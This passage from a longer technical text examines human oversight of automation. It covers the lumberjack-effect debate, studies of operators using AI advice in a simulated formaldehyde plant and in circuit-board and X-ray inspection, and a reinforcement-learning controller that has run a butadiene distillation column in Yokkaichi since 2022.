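Wickens and colleagues object that the stuck valve in this experiment was a failure of the plant, not of the automation. They argue that a proper test would make the procedure system break down, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical fault. A support system that works correctly may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more support may help more. Endsley sided with the experimenters on this point, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the equipment.

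Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that a definition of automation failure limited to the support system is too narrow. It leaves out cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the software followed its rules but acted on wrong sensor data, and the automation had plainly failed from the pilots' point of view. They also argue that a definition covering every misunderstanding between people and machines is too broad, since almost any bad outcome would then confirm the model.

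They distinguish three kinds of failure that automation can bring about, and list human and organisational slips separately. In the pump-housing plant, the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary: a function of the automation is lost | The scheduling server crashes | No schedule |
| Systemic: the automation runs, but something it depends on is wrong | The stock system counts 400 castings that are still on the truck | A normal-looking schedule that the plant can't carry out |
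| Breakdown in interaction: the design hides what the automation is doing | The software has switched from punctual delivery to fewest change-overs without showing it | A feasible schedule in a puzzling order |

These categories overlap, as critics say. If the software never warns about old stock data, the second example is also a case of poor interaction design. Endsley adds that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different categories. The right-hand column suggests that they might, because operators can easily see that a schedule is missing but may not notice that one is wrong. This hypothesis still needs testing, and Skraaning has begun simulator studies of systemic failures.

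In the valve scenario, the procedure stopped because its next step was blocked, so the crews did not have to discover that an instruction presented as certain was wrong. Wickens and colleagues are right that this differs from the breakdowns in the meta-analysis, and Jamieson and Skraaning are right that operators in real plants face such faults. Both sets of results could be correct. More automation may do little harm when an equipment fault visibly stops it, but still leave people poorly prepared when it becomes unavailable or gives wrong advice.

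### Weighing evidence for no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect. Suppose a study finds that planners take 10 seconds longer to notice a fault with more automation, with a standard error of 30 seconds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −49 to +69 seconds, so the result is compatible with no delay but also with a delay of a minute.

The debate therefore produced a proposal to use Bayesian statistics, including for the older studies with professionals. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If one hypothesis is a delay of 60 seconds and the other is no delay, the factor in favour of no delay is

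exp[((60 − 10)² − 10²) / (2 × 30²)] ≈ 3.8,

so the data are 3.8 times as probable if there is no delay. On the scale suggested in the debate, a factor above 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. With four times as much data, the standard error would halve, and the same 10-second result would give a factor of about 200.

But if the lumberjack effect means a delay of only 20 seconds, the observed 10 seconds lie exactly halfway between the two hypotheses and the Bayes factor is 1, which favours neither. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis can be subjective, and their objection applies here because the lumberjack effect predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a loss would matter, preferably before collecting the data. If both sides agreed on that, Bayesian analysis would be better than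 arguing about *p* values, but it couldn't make up for a doubtful awareness measure or a missing routine condition.

### An experiment that would settle it for a factory

A factory study should compare two systems, one on each side of the supposed boundary. One would list the orders at risk after a disturbance and let the planner choose the new sequence. The other would choose the sequence and release it unless the planner stopped it. As far as possible, both should use the same data and screen layout.

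The participants should be working planners, each using a simulation of a plant like their own. They would first build a few schedules manually as a baseline, then work with their assigned system for an hour or two at a time over several weeks. Phone calls and questions from the foreman would interrupt the sessions, because the laboratory effect depended on competing work. Throughout, the researchers would record how late orders were under each system, a routine measure that the nuclear experiment lacked.

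Then the stock figures start to include 400 castings that are still on the truck. The software works properly but plans with the wrong number. This should be the first failure each planner faces, because a later one would be less of a surprise, so the two systems need separate groups of planners. The main measure would be the extra lateness compared with the best schedule still possible when the error appeared. Shortly after the error, the researchers would blank the screen and ask the planners which orders could really start that day. A week later, the server could crash, and some planners could face an ordinary machine breakdown with the scheduler working normally. These later events would help show whether the kind of failure matters, though the planners would be on their guard by then.

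The two sides should agree in advance on the smallest difference that would matter. If that is half a standard deviation, an ordinary comparison needs about 64 planners in each group. If the manual baseline correlates at 0.7 with performance after the failure, adjusting for it reduces the total from about 128 planners to about 70. One company seldom has that many, so several would have to take part. The experiment would be expensive, but probably worth it.

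If planners with the more automated system had fewer late orders in routine weeks but handled the wrong stock figure worse, the lumberjack effect would hold for this kind of work. If the difference in how they handled the wrong figure were reliably smaller than the agreed limit, the effect would not hold, at least for that failure. Even a confirmed effect wouldn't mean that a plant should choose less automation. For example, if automatic choice cuts lateness by two hours a week but adds 30 hours whenever it fails, it reduces total lateness as long as failures are more than 15 weeks apart.

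### From the control room to the planning office

The nuclear experiment's method is the part that carries over most directly. Professionals in a realistic simulation can behave differently from students, so a company that wants to know how its staff cope with a failure should test them on failures that actually occur in its plant.

The result applies best to work that resembles following a procedure, such as starting up a coating line or changing over a press, where an operator can compare the software's step with the correct one in a document. A planner has no such document for checking the sequence of a schedule, so she might accept a poor plan that looks reasonable. The stuck-valve scenario did not test this risk.

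Nuclear crews also work in threes under strict procedures, whereas a planner may work alone and has probably never practised handling a scheduler failure. But she usually has hours to respond, while a reactor crew has minutes, and she can walk to the machine or telephone the supplier. Ordinary disturbances may also keep her in practice. If material often arrives late, she has to keep dealing with the plan even when the software works well. A planner in a very stable plant would get less of this practice and might be closer to the student in front of the gauges than her experience suggests.

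"More automation" is also harder to define in a real plant. For a simulator study in 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing the actions of the controllers, protections and automatic programs, and counting how often people replaced them. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. According to a report for the American aviation authority that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines also wrote policies around a fixed scale of automation levels, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit such a scale.

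The meta-analysis only ranked systems within a single experiment, where the order was clear, so this doesn't undermine its result. But it does limit how a factory can use that result. A plant may have a fully automatic spindle controller, a scheduler that proposes three sequences and a buyer who orders castings from a spreadsheet, and no single degree of automation describes all of that. A factory can more usefully ask, for one particular decision, whether the software shows the planner what is happening or what to do, and how she would find out if it was wrong.

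## Operators working with AI advice in a simulated plant and on an inspection line

Software that advises an operator during a fault can save her time, but she has to decide whether to follow it. In one experiment, students ran a simulated chemical plant with or without such advice. In another, factory workers inspected circuit boards with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong.

### A formaldehyde plant on three screens

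CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems), an EU-funded research project, used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator's control room. One screen shows a diagram of a single section of the plant, such as the methanol tank, where the operator can change settings. A second shows the whole plant. A third shows a list of alarms and a production graph, and the operator can click on an alarm there to open written procedures.

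Both groups had these screens, but only one also had a box showing suggestions. The box named the fault, sometimes before any alarm, and gave a short list of steps with a value for the controller. Participants clicked a button to acknowledge the suggestion and then made the change themselves.

Each participant dealt with three faults, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic control of the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps emptying the tank, so the pressure falls until the operator sets the nitrogen flow manually.
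2. The main nitrogen source fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature control in the heat-recovery section fails, and adjusting the cooling water manually doesn't help. The operator has to call the supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms come in.

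Twenty-three participants worked without the AI and 25 with it, although Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47. The participants were volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and had an hour of training. None of the papers describes them as working control-room operators, so the doubts about student participants apply here too.

### From a nitrogen reading to a recommendation

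The advice comes from two models. The first is an influence diagram, a network that uses probabilities to link readings, possible faults, the operator's options and their consequences. The researchers calculated many of these probabilities from the physics of the plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the software handles the first fault.

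Under automatic control, about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen per hour normally flow into the tank. Suppose the sensor shows much less while the control is still set to automatic. The software checks whether these two readings fit together by calculating

conflict = log [P(automatic) × P(low flow) / P(automatic and low flow)].

The result is positive if the readings occur together less often than they would by coincidence. With invented probabilities of 0.9 for automatic, 0.05 for low flow and 0.01 for both together, the conflict is log 4.5, or about 1.5. The software then adds a possible fault to the readings and calculates again. If a control failure has a probability of 0.01, and the failure and both readings occur together with a probability of 0.009, the conflict becomes log 0.05, or about −3. A negative value means the fault explains the readings, so the software reports a control failure.

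It then ranks the possible actions by expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | *ε*)

*a* is an action, *h* is a possible state of the plant, and *ε* are the readings. *U* is the value of taking that action in that state, and the sum is over all the states. The example below has two actions and two states, with invented losses in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Control has failed (90%) | Brief dip that the control will correct (10%) | Expected utility |
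|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the control on automatic | −200 | 0 | 0.9 × (−200) + 0.1 × 0 = −180 |
| Set the flow manually | −10 | −50 | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−50) = −14 |

The software would recommend setting the flow manually. It would leave the control on automatic only if the probability of a failure were below about 21%. The real model estimates costs the same way, with a tank explosion set at about $1 million. It covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

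The influence diagram works with ranges because exact values would make its tables too large. For the first fault, it gave a recommended nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. The second model, a reinforcement-learning agent trained to keep the plant close to its target values, then produced a value of 5.6. The software shows the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range. The agent never changes a setting itself, unlike a learning controller that runs a process.

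The software's initial diagnosis can be wrong. In the second scenario, it first diagnoses a fault in the automatic control because the readings look the same as in the first scenario. It checks again after ten seconds, finds that the flow is still too low, and recommends the backup source.

### Reaction and recovery

Participants with the AI were much quicker to take control of the process in the first two scenarios. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared how long 21 people from each group took to switch the relevant control to manual and to make the required adjustment.

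| Scenario | Switch to manual, without AI | With AI | Required adjustment, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| 2 | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| 3 | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The differences in switching time were significant in the first two scenarios, but the difference in adjustment time was significant only in the second. Part of the gain may come from learning about the fault earlier. The suggestion box could show a fault before the alarm, while participants without it had to wait for an alarm to know which procedure to open. An earlier alarm might have helped them too, but the experiment didn't include a group with one.

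The evidence on recovery is less clear. Mietkiewicz and colleagues graded participants mainly by how quickly they cleared the critical alarm. The AI group did better in the first scenario and slightly better in the second (*p* = 0.05), but the groups did not differ in the third. Abbas and colleagues averaged the scenarios and found that both groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, with equally serious consequences. The AI group had fewer alarms, opened fewer plant diagrams and kept closer to the values in the procedure manual.

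Abbas and colleagues report in their results section that overall performance was higher without the AI, but in their discussion they say it was higher with it. The dataset, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) describe, is public, so other researchers can check which is correct.

The lack of a clear benefit in the third scenario matters because the researchers designed the system for operators who face too many alarms at once. Participants' results varied widely in that scenario, and with only 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

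### Workload and awareness

When participants rated their workload after each scenario, the two groups gave similar overall scores. Of the six items on the questionnaire, only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with the AI. If the AI had no effect, seven independent tests (the six items and the overall score) would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. The questionnaire is therefore only weak evidence that the AI reduced frustration, and it does not support Mietkiewicz and colleagues' broader conclusion that the AI noticeably reduced workload.

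The physical measurements were mixed. In the first analysis, participants with the AI had a lower heart rate, but the difference was at the edge of significance. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiment in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, adjusting for differences that existed before the fault. They found no significant difference in heart rate (*p* = 0.15), skin temperature or skin conductance. But participants with the AI had pupils 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres smaller during critical alarms (*p* = 0.003), which the researchers interpret as lower mental load.

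There are two reasons to treat that result with caution. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group looked at a different part of the screen. The analysis seems to count each person's three scenarios as independent observations, since it has 84 residual degrees of freedom from 41 participants, and this would make the *p* value too small.

Abbas and colleagues measured situation awareness by questioning participants during the scenarios about what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to result. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, and in particular on the questions about monitoring and intervention. Participants also rated their own awareness after each scenario, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness rose, which is the opposite of what their results show.

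Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with the AI looked more at the suggestion box than at the written procedure. Their gaze stayed longer on each point and moved in smaller, slower jumps. This may help explain their lower awareness scores, since someone who reads "set the flow to 5.6" and does it has little need to look at the rest of the plant. It also fits the earlier finding that people lose awareness when they receive a solution instead of working one out. However, participants who had more alarms tended to score higher on the awareness questions, so the AI group may have scored lower partly because it had fewer alarms to deal with.

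### Following the advice, the procedure or both

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants who had the AI suggestion box preferred the written procedure. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to work through the procedure. Others tried to follow both and sometimes became confused because the two seemed to conflict. When that happened, they tended to stop using the AI.

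Several participants didn't notice the suggestion immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many forgot to press the acknowledgement button, so clicks are a poor measure of how often people used the advice.

Abbas and colleagues chose six people from the AI group based on where each had looked and how closely each had followed the recommended values, then compared them in pairs.

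| Pair | Guidance used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice without much attention to the exact value | Faster recovery, more accurate settings |
| | Advice and exact value | Better awareness, higher workload, more serious consequences |
| 2 | Written procedure | Slower recovery, more alarms, more serious consequences |
| | Advice and exact value | Faster recovery, better awareness |
| 3 | Advice and written procedure | Slower recovery, more alarms, more serious consequences |
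| | Advice and exact value | More accurate settings, better awareness |

In two of the three pairs, the person who used the advice with its exact value did better than the one who relied on the procedure or also consulted it. But the six people were hand-picked and chose their own way of working. A participant who was already struggling may have gone back to the procedure because the advice hadn't helped her. In that case, the procedure did not cause her slow recovery.

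In the AI group, people who kept closer to the recommended values recovered faster and were more aware of the situation, even though the group as a whole was less aware than the one without the AI. These findings can both be true if attentive people are better both at following a changing recommendation and at answering questions about the plant. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to use the advice, the procedure or both.

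### No wrong advice to reject

None of the papers on the experiment describes a scenario with deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's values as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error. In the third scenario, the first recommended repair doesn't work, but the participant soon sees this, and the software then tells her to call the supervisor. The study therefore can't show whether operators would catch a mistake in the advice.

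The fault states that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe include failures of the control, the valve and the nitrogen source, but not a false sensor reading. If the nitrogen sensor stuck at a low value while the flow was normal, the software might therefore report a control failure and recommend more nitrogen for a tank that already had enough. Checking the agent's value against the diagram's range wouldn't help, because both models would use the same false reading.

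The operator could catch the error by opening the tank diagram and seeing that the pressure isn't falling. Participants with the AI opened fewer diagrams and scored lower on the monitoring questions, so they probably would not have looked at it.

Abbas and colleagues propose an extension that could make this harder. They trained a model to predict from the plant's logs whether a participant was about to fail, and report 95.8% accuracy for the third scenario. The software could then offer to take over, but the operator would have to agree. They leave testing this with people to future work. The logs include the gap between the recommended setting and the one the participant chose. An operator who correctly rejects bad advice would also have a large gap, so the software might offer to take over from an operator who is right.

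### Siemens workers and an AI that made five mistakes

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested how people performed with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. In 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, for example with a missing component. They had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per board, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

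An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. All the workers saw the same scores, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect.

The main analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers, leaving out 6 who did not finish in time and 2 who approved every board. The 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average. All of them knew the products and had experience of quality control, so the study is better evidence about professionals than the formaldehyde experiment.

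| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would get 50%, even though 86% of the boards were good. The AI alone reached 95.6%. The average worker who saw the AI's score but no heatmaps did worse than the AI, while almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better.

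The heatmaps did help workers reject wrong verdicts (*p* = 0.007), but this accounts for only a small part of the benefit. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about just five boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. From the percentages, one can estimate the mistakes an average worker made:

| Mistakes per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
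| Correct AI verdicts rejected (of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted (of 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The heatmap prevented about twenty unnecessary rejections of the AI's verdict for every mistake it helped the worker catch. Many of those unnecessary rejections let bad boards through. Workers without heatmaps missed about five defective boards on average, and the AI had correctly flagged at least three of these.

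Everyone also saw the same five wrong verdicts from the AI. Adding more workers would give a more precise figure for these five boards, but wouldn't show whether heatmaps help with other kinds of AI error. The test was too short to show whether workers would become complacent. In addition, 14% of the boards were defective, which is more than the workers would normally see.

### Heatmaps that did not help radiologists reject mistakes

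Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps rejected only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while those without heatmaps rejected 57.7%. The researchers give no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't confirm the factory result.

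The radiologists also accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts with heatmaps (82.1%) than without them (72.4%), so they seem to have agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. The factory workers became better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a worker can compare the coloured spot with the reference picture and see whether the component is there. A radiologist may still not know whether a coloured shadow is a lesion, and the colour may lead her to think it is.

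The reference picture probably also explains why workers without heatmaps rejected as many as 86.4% of the wrong verdicts. People often have nothing comparable to check AI advice against. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a 96.8% agreement rate among users of RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. These users can't look up the right answer when they have to decide, though the high rate doesn't prove that they accept the predictions blindly.

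Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps raised factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large, at 6.3 points, for people recruited online who inspected the same boards with no experience of the task. This casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that explanations work because experts can compare them with what they know about the product. Much of the benefit may come from just showing people where to look.

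A misleading heatmap could then do harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants saw some deliberately biased explanations along with real ones, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. They suggest that the biased explanations may have reduced trust in the AI.

A heatmap can show where a component is missing, but it can't explain a nitrogen setting of 5.6, because there is no location to highlight. For the stuck sensor, a more useful explanation would show the low flow reading next to the tank pressure, along with how the pressure should behave if the diagnosis were right. The operator could then see the contradiction without opening another diagram.

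## A distillation column run by a learning controller since 2022

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, software that learned by trial and error has been setting two valves on a distillation column since January 2022. Operators don't approve each change, but they can switch the software off. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold its synthetic-rubber business, which became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the software. Nearly all the published information about the case comes from these companies.

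### Two valves every fifteen minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates substances by their boiling points, and butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it. Fluctuations in the liquid level can reduce the quality of the product. The column is heated partly by waste heat from other processes and partly by boiler steam, which costs money. The supply of waste heat varies, and a sudden change in the weather can disturb the column.

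Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the task at a Yokogawa user conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

Most automatic valves in such plants use PID control, which compares one measurement with its target and corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sets the targets for the PID loops. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the plant's control system and with advanced process control. They don't describe the attempts,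 so it is hard to judge whether a better conventional controller could have worked.

The team looked for a process with frequent operator actions, a clear objective, useful data and a worthwhile gain. Sakura said the team deliberately avoided loops that conventional control already handled well.

### What the controller observes and what earns a reward

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Zhu, Cui and colleagues presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), using a simulated chemical plant. Yokogawa's accounts of the butadiene column don't fully list the controller's inputs or give its reward formula, but a smaller experiment by Yokogawa and the institute shows how the method works.

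Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested the parent algorithm, KDPP, on three water tanks. Water runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the controller has to hold the bottom tank at 30% by moving a valve above the top tank. The effect of each move arrives late, which makes the task hard to do by hand. The controller observed the three levels, two flows and the valve position. Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points, and received

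reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|).

A level of exactly 30% earned 3 points, and a level of 20% or 40% earned 2. Each trial started with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 moves. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the researchers compared the results with PID control.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned, sensors read once per move | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
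| Learned, sensors read four times per move | 82 s | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The second learned controller had the same reward as the first and differed only in what it observed. Four consecutive readings show whether a level is rising or falling, which probably explains the improvement. The second controller settled much faster than PID but then stayed slightly above the target, while PID was almost exact. The researchers had tuned the PID controller with a classic method that often causes overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

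The column needs a more complicated reward, because saving steam can conflict with keeping the level steady. Suppose the formula deducts 1 point for each percentage point of level error and 3 points for each tonne of steam. The controller would then allow up to 3 percentage points of extra level error to save a tonne of steam. When the plant adopted the algorithm, Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on it in Nara, said that the design of the reward is the key to reinforcement learning. Engineers design the reward before the controller starts running, and operators can't see it by watching the valves move.

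### Small changes of policy, and one valve at a time

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A learning program that switches completely to whatever worked best in the last few trials can easily follow a fluke. FKDPP therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the new policy differs from the old one. Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, give the mathematics. The penalty is 1/*η* times the relative entropy,

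*D* = Σ π_new(*a*) × log [π_new(*a*) / π_old(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions *a*. *D* is zero if the policy stays the same and grows as the two policies diverge. When the actions come from a fixed list, the best new policy under this penalty is

π_new(*a*) ∝ π_old(*a*) × exp[*η* × *Q*(*a*)],

where *Q*(*a*) is the estimated long-term reward of the action.

Suppose the five valve moves start with a probability of 20% each, and the first trials suggest that +1 is worth one point more than the others. With *η* = 0.5, the probability of +1 rises to about 29%. Without the penalty, it would jump to 100%. If later trials suggest that +1 is worth one point less than the others, the next update brings it back to 20%. A real difference between moves shows up consistently across trials, so its effect builds up over many updates.

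This penalty limits how fast the policy changes during training. Separate rules must limit how far a valve can move in the plant.

"Kernel" refers to estimating the value of a situation from similar ones, so the program doesn't have to try every combination of readings. "Factorial" refers to splitting up the actions. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 joint moves, but ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. If a separate agent handles each valve, ten agents choose among only 50 moves in total. In a follow-up, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues again split the actions this way and used a faster approximation to handle the many sensor readings.

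Using several agents makes learning harder, because each has to learn while the others keep changing their behaviour. The penalty helps here too, because it slows those changes. Miao and colleagues note that FKDPP can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and that its agents don't share information during training as they can in newer methods.

The butadiene column has only two valves, so it hardly needs the split. It may not even use several agents. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, said in an interview for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025) that cooperating agents made a later project at the oil company Aramco unique.

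### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020, and the controller gained authority in four steps.

1. **Training in a simulator.** The team built a model of the column from design information and plant data. The algorithm practised on it and needed about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa.
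2. **Engineering review.** Engineers tested the trained controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. Yokogawa (2022) lists the questions they asked: whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions.
3. **Manual entry.** For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
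4. **Direct control.** The controller set the valves itself, within fixed limits.

Sakura named two findings that sent the project back to training: the controller's behaviour was difficult to explain, and its energy benefit was unclear. Being explainable is a demanding requirement for a controller whose valve moves surprised experienced operators, but a surprising move can still pass if engineers can work out afterwards why it helps. The companies give no numerical threshold for either finding and don't describe what would return the controller from direct control to manual entry.

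With one arriving every 15 minutes, operators would have judged about 17,500 recommendations during the six months of manual entry. The share they declined, and how the column behaved afterwards, would show whether the controller was ready much better than a general statement of trust does, but the companies haven't published these figures. Manual entry also tests the controller and the operator together, so if an operator declines a bad recommendation, nobody sees what it would have done to the column or whether the controller would have recovered.

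The companies let the controller change the valve settings itself to reduce the operators' workload, because operators who still had to type in 96 settings a day would have gained little. The controller makes a change only every 15 minutes, so operators would have had enough time to approve each one, as in the formaldehyde experiment.

The controller also probably applies a fixed policy until engineers replace it, rather than continuing to learn in the plant. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes the algorithm as constantly learning. But it also describes training a model before installing it at the site, and Gopalakrishnan said that Yokogawa trains its models on a separate system. A fixed policy is easier to supervise than one that keeps changing, but it can't adapt if the column gradually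 changes.

### Safety layers around the controller

Sakura's principle was that the AI model should never be the only safety barrier. The plant kept the protections it already had and added limits for the controller. Each layer works differently:

| Layer | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based limits | Restrict what the controller may do | The controller asks for a valve opening of 80%, but the limit is 60% |
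| Alarms | Call the operator | The level leaves its normal range |
| Operator stop | Returns the valves to the operator | She distrusts a series of valve moves |
| Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Block an action or stop equipment under fixed conditions | A pump stops before it runs dry |

The companies also planned how staff should respond if the AI system malfunctioned. None of these layers requires anyone to understand the learned policy. The engineer who sets the 60% limit only has to know which valve openings are safe, and the interlock works the same way whether a person or a program caused the problem.

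The layers protect the plant only to the extent that they are independent. If the controller, the alarm and the interlock all read the same level sensor and it sticks at 50%, all three will treat the level as normal. A separate sensor for the interlock would avoid this. The companies say the control system works together with emergency shutdown systems, but don't specify which sensors each uses.

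The operator stop has a different weakness. Stopping the AI returns the column to conventional operation, in which these two valves were adjusted by hand, so the stop depends on an operator who can still adjust them.

### Thirty-five days, a year and four years

The first period of direct control lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies had decided beforehand that a successful run must last at least 30 days. The run ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. All the product met its specification, and Sakura said there was no manual takeover. Yokogawa's wording at the time was slightly weaker: "basically, no human intervention was required".

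At the old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in those 840 hours, so the controller clearly replaced a lot of manual work. The run is weaker evidence about rare problems. Hasegawa wrote that the column had already produced good butadiene most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. If upsets had happened once a month on average, operators would have had about a 31% chance of going 35 days without one. The run also took place only in winter.

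The following year was a better test. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller kept the column stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, with no problems observed, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. In the 2026 talk, Sakura said it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. This does not rule out other problems, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection to the control system, that could have forced operators to take over.

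The accounts also differ on how well the controller coped with changes to the plant. In 2023, Yokogawa cited as a sign of robustness that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. But Yokogawa's customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance that ended the first run. These statements could both be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model would have worked but the engineers preferred a better one. The companies haven't published a version history, so four years of operation doesn't show that one trained policy worked for the whole period.

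### What the 40% refers to

A footnote to the 2023 announcement compares the controller's steam use with the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". Donepudi and colleagues describe the saving more broadly, as about 40% of the column's steam consumption. The difference could be large. If the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, including 4 to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 4 tonnes would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total.

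The companies don't publish the tonnes of steam, the months they compared or any adjustment for weather, production volume or the supply of waste heat. If other parts of the plant gave off more waste heat in the test year, the column would have needed less steam under any controller. The companies also compared the controller only with manual control. Some of the saving may come from adjusting the valves more often than a person can, which a different automatic controller might also do.

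Gopalakrishnan told Purdum that the customer, ENEOS Materials, had itself calculated and approved the figure of almost 40% that he gave for carbon dioxide. That is better than a supplier's estimate, since ENEOS Materials pays for the steam, but the company also helped to develop the application and has publicly celebrated its success. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a measurement. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the project, and the research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources to support the claim that the adoption was a world first, but neither the subsidy nor the search is a check on steam use.

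ENEOS Materials could produce much stronger evidence by returning the column to manual control for one week in every quarter and comparing that week with the weeks before and after. The company would lose about 8% of the annual saving. Even if steam use per tonne of butadiene varied by 10% from week to week, four manual weeks would be enough to show a real difference of 40%. But the operators would be out of practice, which would make the controller look better than it is, so the company should also compare the manual weeks with records from before 2022.

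### Phone calls about the stop button

One member of the plant's staff recalls several calls during the first run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. The operators were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, but no one took manual control in those 35 days.

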